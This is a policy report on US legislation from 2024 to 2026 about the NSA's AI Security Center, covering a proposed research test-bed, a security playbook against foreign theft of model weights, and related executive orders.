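# Bills in Congress on the NSA's AI Security Center and the Protection of AI Developers, 2024 to 2026

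## The NSA's AI Security Center and the kinds of help Congress has considered

The AI Security Center is an office of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that works on the security of artificial intelligence systems. The NSA announced it in September 2023, and Congress gave it a basis in statute in December 2024 through Section 6504. A year later, through Section 6601, Congress required guidance on protecting AI technology from theft by foreign states. Since 2024, members of Congress have also proposed legislation under which the center would run a secure computing environment for outside researchers, write a security playbook for AI companies, share intelligence about foreign threats, or receive the most powerful models before release.

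These jobs are easy to confuse, but they affect the security of AI developers (the companies that train advanced AI models) in different ways. Examining a model shows what it can do and very little about whether a foreign intelligence service could copy it. To find that out, someone has to try copying the model, with the company's permission.

### The NSA's two missions

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which now also uses the name Department of War. It collects foreign signals intelligence by intercepting the communications and electronic signals of foreign targets, and it protects sensitive American systems against other states. The NSA says its intelligence goes to policymakers and the armed forces. Its protective work covers "national security systems", the government networks that carry classified information or that military and intelligence operations depend on, with a focus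 on the "defence industrial base", the companies that supply the military. NSA staff also produce the codes that secure American weapons, according to the NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*.

The main reason to involve the NSA in protecting private companies is that it handles both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity. An agency that listens to foreign hackers can sometimes warn their targets. In 2020 the NSA set up the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center to do this. The center works with companies and draws on what the NSA (2024) calls insights from foreign signals intelligence.

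Bailey Bickley, who runs the Collaboration Center's work with defence contractors, told a podcast from the careers site ClearanceJobs that the NSA has unusual knowledge of foreign states' plans and capabilities, but that inside the United States "we rightly lack visibility" into how those states target company networks. So the NSA may know that a foreign service is interested in a company but not how well the company would withstand an attack, which it could learn only if the company let it look.

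### How the center began and what it published

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center at the National Press Club in Washington on 28 September 2023. Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), an Associated Press report, connects the decision to an earlier NSA study that identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. Nakasone placed the new office inside the Collaboration Center. Clark (2023) reported for the Defense Department's news service, in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, that the office brought together AI security work previously spread across several agency teams.

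Descriptions of whom the center serves differ. In its review of the year, the NSA (2023) gave the center the task of promoting the secure development and adoption of AI within national security systems and the defence industrial base. On that description, the center serves the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors, and it serves a company that trains models and sells them to the public only if that company also does defence work. Nakasone described a broader role in his speech. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him as promising that the center would help industry understand threats to its intellectual property, and according to Clark's report, he warned that malicious foreign actors must not be able to steal American AI capabilities.

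In the same speech, Nakasone defined AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", a definition that fits a corrupted or manipulated model much better than a stolen one. General Timothy Haugh, who succeeded him as director, kept both ideas. In 2024 Haugh described the center's value as protecting intellectual property and defending models so that people use them properly, according to Clark's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*.

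By the time Congress legislated in December 2024, the center had published one document of its own, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, on 15 April 2024. The NSA (2024) described it as the center's first release, although the agency had issued guidance on securing AI with British and other partners in November 2023. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom helped write the April document. The NSA planned further papers on subjects including data security, model security, incident response, and model testing and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). The paper on data security came out in May 2025, after the first statute.

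The NSA's April 2024 paper, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, is for organisations that run AI systems somebody else has built, rather than for the developers of those systems. It refers readers who want advice on design and development to the earlier international guidelines.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" on their websites and in other non-statutory documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order does not change the wording of statutes. Federal web pages may therefore give the AI Security Center a different name from the one in the law.

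### What a foreign state would want, and how it might get it

The most obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Weights are data, so a thief can copy them without removing the original, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. The NSA and its partners call weights a particularly critical component to protect, because they embody the computing power, data and algorithmic refinements that went into training. A state that steals the weights gets the trained model without paying to develop it.

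Training methods are worth stealing too. A state that learns how a developer prepares its data or makes training more efficient can apply the knowledge to its own next model, whereas stolen weights age as newer models come out. In a national security memorandum of October 2024 the White House, then under President Biden, grouped such things under the name "critical technical artifacts", items that would substantially lower the cost of recreating or using powerful AI. It judged that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain the fruits of American AI work. (That is a judgement about intentions, and different from a count of thefts.)

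Hackers can steal a model's weights by breaking into the company's network, finding the weights and copying them. The Biden memorandum also listed insiders, research collaborations and investment schemes among the methods that competitors have used to collect American scientific knowledge. An insider may be an employee who already has the passwords and whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited or pressured. Attackers can also go through suppliers, since developers depend on outside firms for chips, software and data centers. The memorandum directed the intelligence agencies to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways for foreign actors to compromise them.

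Someone can also take much of a model's value without breaking in. In distillation, they send the model a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers. Developers can prevent this mostly by spotting suspicious customers, and security against break-ins does not help.

Different routes to the weights need different defences. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends requiring two people to authorise any access to the weights, which mainly hinders a lone insider. It also recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a separate hardware device, so that an intruder who copies the files cannot use them. Its other recommendations include keeping weights in an isolated storage zone and switching off hardware connections that the system does not need. A company could adopt all of these measures and still get one setting wrong. A test that covers only the network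 would not show whether a bribed engineer or a compromised supplier could reach the weights.

### Five kinds of help

The NSA could give a developer five kinds of help, which require very different things of the company: studying threats, writing guidance, sharing intelligence, testing models, and testing the developer's defences.

Studying a threat means working out who might attack AI systems, how they might do it, and where the weak points are. The NSA study that preceded the center is an example. The government can do this kind of work entirely internally. The work may lead to something useful later, but developers may never learn what the analysts found or change anything they do.

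Guidance puts such findings into a form that companies can use. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* is an example, and like other security guidance it is not binding. It recommends that organisations bring in outside security experts to carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system, before they deploy an AI system. The paper does not offer the NSA's own services for these tests.

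Intelligence sharing is more specific and becomes outdated sooner. A useful warning might identify which group is active this month, what kind of firm it is targeting and which internet addresses it is using. The NSA's Collaboration Center offers free threat intelligence to companies that have Defense Department contracts or access to the department's non-public information. It also offers a filter that stops a contractor's computers from connecting to malicious websites. The filter combines commercial data with the NSA's own knowledge, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DoD Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Services*, so a company can benefit from intelligence without reading it. Eligibility depends on having defence business, not on how valuable a company's model weights are.

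Model testing means examining what a model can do or how someone could manipulate it. The Biden memorandum gave the AI Security Center 120 days to develop a way to run rapid classified tests of whether models could help with offensive cyber operations. President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026, but he had already given the NSA a related job. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

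None of this checks the developer's own security. It could even make theft slightly easier. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. The order calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections on whatever developers hand over, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

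Testing a developer's defences, also called red teaming, means trying, with permission, to break into its networks, buildings or staff accounts as a hostile state would. The NSA already does a limited version of this for defence contractors. Its automated penetration tests attack a contractor's internal network, report weaknesses, suggest fixes and can check whether the fixes worked. The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, a separate body, offers a fuller service called adversary emulation, which may include fake phishing messages to see whether staff give up their passwords. Neither service includes sending people to talk their way into a data center.

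The executive branch has come close to offering this last kind of help to AI companies, though in loose terms. On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the NSA, through the AI Security Center, and three other senior officials to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, by 3 October. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, better physical and cyber security for data centers, and "joint AI red-team exercises". The memorandum doesn't define these exercises, which could equally mean attacking a company's defences or trying to make a model misbehave, as AI researchers usually use the term. A more lasting arrangement would need a statute, because a president can withdraw a memorandum at will, as Trump had just done with Biden's.

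### How a bill moves, and why AI law travels in defence bills

After a senator or representative introduces a bill, the presiding officer refers it to the committee that handles its subject, which for bills about the NSA is often an intelligence committee. Most bills get no further. If the committee's leaders take one up, members can amend it and vote to report it, which sends it back to the full chamber, usually with a written report that explains the text. The bill then goes on the chamber's calendar, the list of business ready for debate, but the leadership does not have to call a vote on it. To become law, a bill has to pass both the House and the Senate in identical words and then get the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

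All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. The present Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. A sponsor who wants to try again must start over with a new bill. The unfinished bills of 2024 expired in the same way when the previous Congress ended in January 2025.

The other way to pass the text is to add it to a bill that is going to pass anyway, usually the defence authorization act, which sets military policy each year. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that people in Washington treat these acts as "must pass" and that they typically have strong support from both parties. The version that became law in December 2025 also contained the year's intelligence authorization, which sets policy for the spy agencies. CSET counted 37 sections on AI in that act and found that most of the AI provisions Congress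 has passed are in defence authorization acts. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI provisions passed since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Putting AI provisions in the defence bill helps their sponsors because a few pages in an act of 1,259 pages need no separate debate, and few members will vote down the whole bill to stop them. This route probably also affects what sponsors ask for. The defence and intelligence committees write the bills that reliably pass and oversee the NSA, so a task for the NSA fits into such a bill more easily than a new duty on private companies would.

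But the House and Senate each write their own version of the defence act, and negotiators then settle on a single text. They can narrow a provision, rewrite it or leave it out. A proposal approved in committee can be dropped at this stage without any member having to vote against it specifically.

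## The 2024 proposal for a research test-bed and the law that left it out

The idea of a research test-bed at the NSA comes from S. 4230, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Senators Mark Warner (D-Virginia) and Thom Tillis (R-North Carolina) introduced it on 1 May 2024. By the end of July, Warner was sponsoring a version of the center's charter without the test-bed. Section 6504, the law Congress passed that December, also leaves it out.

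### The Secure AI Act

Most of the bill was about keeping records. NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department, would have added flaws in AI systems to the government's database of software flaws and set up a public database of AI accidents and attacks, filled partly by voluntary reports from companies and researchers. CISA would have made similar changes to the list of known flaws it sponsors, and worked with the NSA and NIST on risks in the supply chain for AI models, such as the use of foreign workers to label training data. The focus on record-keeping is probably why the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee rather than the Intelligence Committee, which Warner chaired.

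The center appears only in the bill's last section. Warner and Tillis argued that attacks on AI systems often look very different from ordinary hacking, and that the government's systems for tracking cyber threats did not reflect this. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024), they wanted the center to "drive counter-AI research" (their term for techniques that subvert AI systems is counter-AI). IBM and the technology trade association ITI endorsed the bill, and IBM urged Congress to fund the work adequately.

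The bill would have given the NSA's director 90 days to establish the center. The NSA had already announced the center, so the bill would only have made the agency's own initiative a legal requirement.

### How the test-bed would have worked

An outside researcher studying a commercial AI model can usually do little more than send it questions and read the answers. A test-bed would let the researcher attack the model in a controlled setting without disrupting a product that other people are using.

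Warner and Tillis's bill would have opened the test-bed to company and university researchers for research on AI security, with the NSA subsidising their use of it. Other federal agencies could have used it at their own expense. The bill did not set the size of the subsidy or authorise money for it. To limit costs, the NSA was to rely as far as practicable on computing infrastructure and other resources provided under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

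Researchers could also have studied other companies' proprietary models there, but only with the consent of the "vendors", the bill's word for the companies that supply them. The director was to find ways of getting qualified independent researchers access to these models, "including potential contractual incentives". The bill doesn't explain what these incentives would be. One possibility is better terms on a government contract for a developer that lends a model. That might persuade a company that sells to the government, but a developer with no government business could simply have declined. (Warner took a much harder line in 2026, with a bill for compulsory access to models before release.)

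The rule on publication favoured researchers, because the NSA could restrict what they published only as far as necessary to protect classified information, or proprietary information about a model that a vendor had supplied. The rule would have led to disputes in practice, since the bill does not define proprietary information and a developer could argue that a detailed account of a successful attack reveals how its model works. The bill also does not specify whether researchers must warn the developer before they publish so that it could fix the flaw.

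The biggest gap is in what "access" means. A developer might have copied its model weights into the NSA's environment, or it might have kept the weights and given researchers a connection to the model. The bill's wording fits both. With the weights in hand, researchers can examine the inside of the model and run many more kinds of attack, but the weights are then in one more place from which a foreign state could steal them. With only a connection, the weights stay at home and the research is shallower.

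Researchers using the test-bed would have examined AI models. The bill's definition of an AI security vulnerability gives four examples of techniques for exploiting the AI system itself: data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from), evasion attacks (inputs designed to cause errors), privacy-based attacks and abuse attacks. Research on these could help a developer indirectly, for instance by showing that outsiders can extract secrets about a model through ordinary questions, but it would not have tested the developer's own defences.

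### The House version

On 20 September 2024 Representatives Deborah Ross and Don Beyer, both Democrats, introduced a House counterpart, H.R. 9737 (U.S. House of Representatives, *To improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents*, 2024). The bill kept the center and the test-bed. Its section on the center, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *Secure A.I. Act* (2024), matches the Senate's, including the subsidy, the need for vendors' consent and the limits on publication.

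Ross and Beyer did change the part on incident reporting, adding protection for employees and contractors who report AI incidents to the new database or to Congress. An employer could not dismiss or otherwise punish them for reporting, or require them to ask permission first. This could have mattered for security, since a developer's staff are often the first to know about a break-in or a careless practice.

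Both bills expired in committee when that Congress ended in January 2025. LegiScan's *US HB9737* (2024) lists the Senate bill's last action as its referral to the Commerce Committee. The House bill went to several committees, and its last action was a referral to a subcommittee on cybersecurity on the day it was introduced, according to FastDemocracy's *Secure A.I. Act of 2024* (2024).

### Into the intelligence bill

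Warner had a bill of his own that was much more likely to pass and did not depend on the Commerce Committee. On 3 June 2024, as chairman of the Intelligence Committee, he reported S. 4443, the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), which went straight onto the Senate's calendar.

Section 505 of that bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), repeats the Secure AI Act's section on the center almost word for word, including the contractual incentives for vendors and the duty to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute, an office of NIST. Section 510 includes the act's plans for databases of flaws and incidents. The Intelligence Committee had therefore adopted most of the Secure AI Act, which was still waiting in the Commerce Committee.

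The test-bed was the center's most prominent function at this point. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4443, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) explains Section 505 in one sentence, and the test-bed is the only function of the center it mentions.

Section 504 of the same bill had more to do with foreign spying than the test-bed did. It gave the president 180 days to issue procedures for sharing information about threats to and from AI. AI companies, sellers of computing power, commercial users and independent researchers could use the procedures to warn the government. They might report signs that someone had compromised an AI system or its supply chain, or the use of AI to write malicious software or design dangerous organisms. Federal agencies could also brief AI companies and sellers of computing power about "potential or confirmed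 foreign exploitation of their systems" and about the plans of hostile states.

Such a briefing could have helped a developer find an intruder, but the text provides only that agencies "may" give one. The summary in AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 504* (2024) overstates this provision by describing the briefings as mandatory. Section 504 did not name the NSA or the center either. The president was to tell Congress later which agencies would lead the work with industry.

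The House Intelligence Committee's bill for the same year, H.R. 8512, had nothing on the center. Mike Turner, the committee's Republican chairman, introduced it on 22 May 2024, and the committee reported an amended version on 11 September. The five sections in the technology part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) cover the approval of secure rooms for classified work, the security of research grants, biotechnology, and delays in security clearances and in polygraph tests. The House therefore entered negotiations without a provision that either supported the Senate's design for the center or offered an alternative.

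### How the test-bed disappeared

The cut came early, in July 2024. Warner and Marco Rubio, the Intelligence Committee's senior Republican, wanted to attach their whole bill to the Senate's defence authorization act, and they submitted it as an amendment twice. Section 505 of the first version, in the Congressional Record (2024) for 11 July, still has the complete test-bed. The second version, in the Congressional Record's *Text of Amendments* (2024) for 31 July, omits the test-bed, researchers' access to proprietary models, and the coordination with the AI Safety Institute. Submitting an amendment only puts a text on file, so no senator had to vote on the change.

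The test-bed's own sponsor removed it more than four months before the final bargaining in December, so it was not dropped in that bargaining. The removal also came seven weeks before Ross and Beyer introduced a House bill that still contained the test-bed.

There appears to be no published reason for leaving out the test-bed. The most likely place for one is the official explanation of the final act, which Turner submitted on 17 December and which appears in that day's Congressional Record (2024), but it does not mention the center. The two intelligence committees also prepared a classified annex describing their decisions in detail, so there may be a reason that the public cannot read. Turner's statement also orders agencies to follow all "direction" in the Senate committee's earlier report, which describes the test-bed. This probably does not restore the test-bed, because the sentence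 in that report only describes a section that Congress did not enact.

Other changes in the 31 July text suggest an explanation. Warner and Rubio also removed the section on NIST's and CISA's databases, a section on sanctions against states that sponsor ransomware, and one on tampering with the labels that identify manipulated media. Other committees oversee much of what those sections covered. The same version added the Commerce and Judiciary Committees, among others, to the list of committees that the president would have to brief under Section 504. These changes probably came from talks with committees that objected to an intelligence bill covering matters they oversee. Support from those committees mattered. When the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee filed a package of 93 amendments to the defence bill in September, all of them had the backing of the relevant committees,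 according to Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024).

That would explain the loss of the AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST and so falls under the Commerce Committee. It explains the loss of the test-bed less well, because the NSA would have run the test-bed itself. The cost of the subsidy, or reluctance at the NSA to host outside researchers, could equally have been the reason. All of these explanations are guesses based on the order of events.

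### What became law

The House passed the final defence act by 281 votes to 140 on 11 December 2024, and the Senate passed it by 85 to 14 a week later. President Biden signed it on 23 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA*. The act included the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), which contains the center's charter as Section 6504.

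| Provision | Section 505 (June 2024) | Warner–Rubio text (31 July 2024) | Section 6504 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research test-bed | Yes | No | No |
| Researchers' access to proprietary models, with consent | Yes | No | No |
| Coordination with the AI Safety Institute | Yes | No | No |
| Guidance against counter-AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promoting secure adoption of AI by national security systems and defence contractors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
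| Other functions the director considers appropriate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director's power to close the center after three years | No | No | Yes |

The duty to write guidance depends on the definition of "counter-artificial intelligence", which stayed the same from the first bill to the law. The term covers techniques to extract information about an AI system's behaviour or characteristics, or to learn how to manipulate the system. The purpose must be to subvert the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that system or a neighbouring one, which means exposing its secrets, corrupting how it works or stopping it from working. The definition easily covers someone who sends a model thousands of questions to find out how to get past its safeguards.

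Theft of model weights fits the definition less well. A thief who copies the weights breaches the system's confidentiality, and one could call the weights information about its characteristics. But the definition seems to have been written for probing and manipulation, and an engineer who leaves with a copy on a drive does neither. The NSA could have read its duty broadly enough to include theft, but it did not have to until a year later, when Congress directly addressed theft by foreign states in Section 6601.

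The duty to promote secure adoption of AI follows the NSA's narrow 2023 description of the center, so it does not help developers with no defence business. The only specific benefit the 2024 law offers them is any guidance the center publishes.

The third function is a catch-all, "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate". Warner and Tillis had included it in their original bill, so negotiators did not add it to make up for the missing test-bed. The director could still use it to build a test-bed and invite researchers in, but doesn't have to, and those researchers would have no statutory promise of a subsidy or of freedom to publish. The Senate Intelligence Committee evidently did not think the catch-all was enough, since it revived the test-bed in its bill for fiscal 2027.

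Congress also dropped the threat briefings. Section 504 was still in the 31 July text, in a narrower form focused on foreign actors, but the final act has nothing like it. Agencies can brief AI companies without a statute, and Section 504 would not have forced them to, but it would have set a deadline for establishing the procedures and named an agency for developers to call. Congress did order a strategy for sharing intelligence, including warnings about economic espionage, with American companies working on critical minerals projects abroad. Both the House and Senate bills had a version of the minerals provision, but only the Senate's had the AI provision.

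The final text added the power to close the center. The NSA's director may do so without a vote of Congress, but no earlier than 23 December 2027, three years after the law took effect. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining why, including how effective the center has been and what else the NSA could do with the resources. For a closure on the first possible date, that report would be due by 23 June 2027. Section 6504 sets no minimum for the center's staff or budget, so the director could let it shrink even before December 2027.

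## The House Advanced AI Security Readiness Act and its security playbook

On 11 June 2025 four members of the House introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The bill would have the center work out how to stop foreign states from stealing AI models, whereas Warner and Tillis had wanted it to host research on attacks against models. The NSA's director, acting through the AI Security Center "or successor office", would write a set of strategies called the AI Security Playbook. Because the bill mentions a successor, the duty to write the playbook would survive if the director closed the center, which Section 6504 allows from December 2027.

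The bill's four sponsors held senior positions on relevant House panels. Darin LaHood (R-Illinois) chaired the Intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA, and Josh Gottheimer (D-New Jersey) was its senior Democrat. John Moolenaar (R-Michigan) chaired the select committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi (D-Illinois) was its senior Democrat. The bill went to the Intelligence Committee, where three of the four sponsors sat.

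### What the bill counts as theft

The playbook would protect "covered AI technologies", meaning advanced AI systems whose capabilities would, in the director's judgement, pose a grave threat to national security if a hostile party obtained them. The bill's examples include systems that match or exceed human experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, in hacking, in persuasion or in research, and systems that can act autonomously or improve themselves. The definition covers systems built by companies, the government or a partnership of the two.

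Since these are only examples, the director could cover a weaker system or leave out one that seems to fit. The bill sets no procedure for the decision, and the NSA would not have to tell a company that its model counts. In a regulation that would be a serious flaw. It matters much less here, because a company with a covered model has no new duties and the decision only settles what the playbook is about. (Executive Order 14409 later gave the NSA's director a similar choice over "covered frontier models", based on cyber capabilities alone.)

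The bill defines "technology theft" as any unauthorised acquisition, replication or appropriation of a covered system or its components, by any means. The components include model weights, architectures (the internal design of a model) and "core algorithmic insights". The means include hacking, insiders and side-channel attacks, in which a spy deduces secrets from physical traces such as a computer's power use. They also include the exploitation of public interfaces, which should cover distillation. This definition is far clearer than Section 6504's definition of counter-AI, which fits the theft of weights poorly.

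The bill states its purpose as defence against theft, which leaves out sabotage. Someone who corrupts a training run or disables a data center's cooling has not acquired anything. The playbook might still deal with sabotage by hackers, because one of its required parts covers "cyber threats" in general.

The bill covers theft by "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors" capable of it. It doesn't name China, and its wording would apply equally to an allied government or a wealthy criminal group, but not to an employee without a backer who leaks the weights out of anger.

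### What the playbook would have to contain

The first of the five elements the bill requires is an account of potential vulnerabilities in advanced AI data centers and among the developers able to produce covered systems. The NSA would focus on problems that are unique to AI or worse there than in ordinary computing. For example, a company can't keep a model's weights offline, as it could an old archive, while its staff are experimenting on the model and its customers are using it.

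This focus makes sense for an agency that doesn't want to repeat standard advice, but a foreign intelligence service will use whatever works, including a reused password or an outdated server. The bill also doesn't specify whether the NSA should warn a particular company about a weakness it finds there, though the wording "among" developers suggests an overview of the whole industry.

Next, the NSA would identify the components or information that, if stolen, would "meaningfully contribute" to the thief's own progress. The bill mentions models and their key components, and insights into how developers train, run and engineer advanced systems. The idea is close to the "critical technical artifacts" in President Biden's 2024 memorandum. A developer could use such a list to decide where to focus its security effort, since it can't lock up everything without halting research. Insights will be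 hard to protect because an engineer can remember a training method and take it to another job, which encryption can't prevent. The list would also help foreign spies, which is one good reason to classify some of it.

The third element, strategies to detect, prevent and respond to cyber threats, is the closest to a practical manual, but it's narrower than the bill's definition of theft. Insider threats, staff vetting and counterintelligence appear only in the fifth element, as topics to consider in a study of government involvement. The NSA could still advise private companies about bribed engineers, since the playbook's overall purpose is to stop theft by any means, but no element specifically requires that advice. The sponsors promise "cyber and physical security strategies" in their summary, published by Josh Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation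 to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), but the bill never uses the word "physical".

### The study of a government-run AI project

The last two elements are unlike anything in the 2024 bills. The NSA would have to identify "the levels of security, if any," that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. It would then analyse how the government would be involved and describe a hypothetical project to build covered systems "in a highly secure governmental environment".

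The reasoning behind this seems to be that companies can't hold off some attackers alone. A developer can buy better locks and hire better security engineers, but it can't issue security clearances, run a counterintelligence investigation or intercept a foreign service's messages. If protecting a model against the most capable states requires those powers, the model will stay exposed unless the government takes part. The bill would have the NSA identify the point at which government involvement becomes necessary.

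It does so cautiously, since the words "if any" let the NSA answer that no level of security requires government involvement. In that case the analysis in the fifth element would arguably have no subject, because it covers only the levels that the NSA has identified. The bill also mentions development and oversight together, although they are very different. Under oversight, a company would keep building its models while officials checked how it protected them, whereas government development might move the work into a government facility.

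For the hypothetical project, the NSA would have to consider at least the following:

- cybersecurity protocols and the protection of model weights
- insider threats, including staff vetting and decisions on security clearances
- access controls
- counterintelligence and measures against espionage
- contingency and emergency response plans

These are all security questions. The bill doesn't require the NSA to address what the project would cost, who would own the resulting models, whether developers could refuse to join, or how much the precautions would slow the research. The last of these may be the most important omission. American security clearances ordinarily go only to citizens, so a project that required them could lose many of the researchers it needed. A country could in principle protect its best model perfectly and fall behind while doing so. The NSA might well raise these issues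 anyway, but Congress could receive everything the bill requires and still not know whether the project was a good idea.

"Governmental environment" is also vague. It could mean a federal laboratory staffed by federal employees, or a guarded building where a company's own staff work on a government network. The second would disrupt the industry much less.

In June 2026 Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, proposed a demonstration program. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, published by the House Rules Committee, would have the Defense Department, in consultation with the NSA, build and test highly secure data centers designed to resist attacks by nation-states. The program would not move any developer's work into the data centers, but unlike a written description of a hypothetical project, it would produce evidence about what such security requires.

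### How the NSA would learn about developers

The NSA does not know much about how AI companies protect themselves, so H.R. 3919 would require its director to learn from prominent AI developers and researchers. The director would have to review industry documents, interview experts, host roundtables and panels, and visit facilities where companies develop AI.

The documents include "preparedness frameworks" and "scaling policies", in which developers publish the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. The bill's terms resemble the names that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their policies. These documents are a reasonable place to start, but they record only what a company has promised. Interviews would help show what it actually does, if staff speak frankly. A visit would let NSA experts see how a building's security works in practice, but a guided visit wouldn't test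 it against an attempted break-in.

The bill assigns all these duties to the director. It gives the NSA no power to demand documents or enter buildings, so a developer could decline a visit or show the NSA only the strongest parts of its security. Companies that take security seriously would probably be the most willing to cooperate, so the NSA might overestimate how secure the industry is.

The bill's wording is also inconsistent. It says the purpose of the engagement is "to assess and anticipate the capabilities" of highly advanced AI systems, but the documents that the NSA would review concern security. The sponsors presumably wanted the NSA to cover both, and the agency would probably need to ask developers about their defences to write the first element of the playbook. Still, an official who read the stated purpose narrowly could spend a facility visit discussing the next model's capabilities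 instead of security.

The bill exempts these activities from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires outside groups advising the government to meet in public and open their records. The exemption is easy to defend, since no company would describe its weaknesses in an open meeting, but outsiders would struggle to tell which developers had influenced the advice.

The NSA would also have to work with a federally funded research and development center, a private institution that does long-term research for the government. The center must already have studied how to secure AI models against states. This seems to describe RAND, which runs several such centers and published a 2024 study that sorted protections for model weights into five security levels, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. The bill doesn't name RAND, but its phrase "levels of security" may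 well come from that study.

### Who would see the playbook, and who would pay

The director would send the intelligence committees a first report within 90 days of the bill becoming law, summarising progress, outlining the remaining sections and sharing any early insights. A final report would follow within 270 days. Nine months is a short time for work that includes visits across the industry and the design of a hypothetical national project. The bill doesn't require updates, so the NSA could let the finished playbook go out of date.

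The final report would need a public version and an unclassified version suitable for "relevant individuals", including people in the private sector. It could also have a classified annex. The unclassified portion of the playbook would contain "general guidelines and best practices", while the detailed methods and intelligence assessments could go in the annex.

General guidelines already exist, including *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. A developer would gain much more from learning which techniques a particular foreign intelligence service uses against companies like itself, information the NSA would probably classify. The bill doesn't provide clearances for developers' staff or require the NSA to brief them on the annex, so the companies might never see the most useful parts of the playbook, even though Congress would.

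In *Review* (2025), Coyle, who writes about the security of industrial sites, notes that the bill authorises no funding. The NSA would have to pay for the visits, the analysis and the research center's work out of its existing budget.

Under the bill, nothing in the fourth element, on security levels that need government involvement, may be read to "authorize or require any regulatory or enforcement action". The NSA might conclude that a company could not be secure without federal oversight, but that conclusion would have no legal effect. The clause covers only that element, but the other four don't give the NSA any power over companies either.

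### The sponsors' case

The sponsors based their case mainly on China. In Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*, LaHood said China steals American data and infiltrates American systems as part of a plan to replace the United States. He also argued that the American lead in AI was short and that the winner of the competition would gain militarily and economically.

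The short lead supports the bill less clearly than LaHood suggested. One theft could wipe out the lead, but a rival only a few months behind would gain only those months by stealing the weights, less than a rival years behind would gain. The argument for protecting weights is strongest if a few months matter a great deal, as they might if a model were a major military asset or could speed up the development of the next one.

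As evidence, the sponsors cited DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Gottheimer's office said there is evidence that it used "illegal distillation techniques" to take insights from American models. But distillation doesn't require a break-in, and most of the playbook would be about break-ins. The NSA could still help counter distillation, for instance by identifying who is behind a group of suspicious accounts. The bill's definition of theft is broad enough to allow this.

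Some of what LaHood told Fox News has little to do with H.R. 3919. He mentioned chips smuggled through Singapore, which another of his bills, the Chip Security Act, was meant to address. According to the article, he also said the AI bill would restrict investment in China, but H.R. 3919 has no such provision. The summary from Gottheimer's office also overstates the bill by saying it would protect AI systems "by implementing cybersecurity standards", since the bill would not implement any. Krishnamoorthi more accurately said the NSA would map the vulnerabilities and "chart a path forward".

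Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy, endorsed the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, called it a first step toward "hardening lab security", according to MacKenzie's *New Bill Would Create "AI Security Playbook"*. The group relied on research by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that leading American labs were vulnerable to theft and sabotage, and that fairly cheap attacks could put them out of action for months. These findings directly support the bill's protections against theft and are a reason to extend it to sabotage.

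The group also cited expert estimates that the United States was years away from being able to protect weights against well-resourced state attacks. If those estimates are right, they are a strong reason to start now, but general advice produced in nine months won't do much to provide that protection. In that case, the study of government involvement looks like the most valuable part of the bill.

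### Doubts about a voluntary playbook

Coyle thought that the lack of money and regulatory power removed most of what might worry Republicans, but doubted that the bill had enough support from both parties to pass under suspension of the rules, a fast House procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. Coyle hoped the playbook would become a starting point for binding requirements under a later Congress less hostile to regulation.

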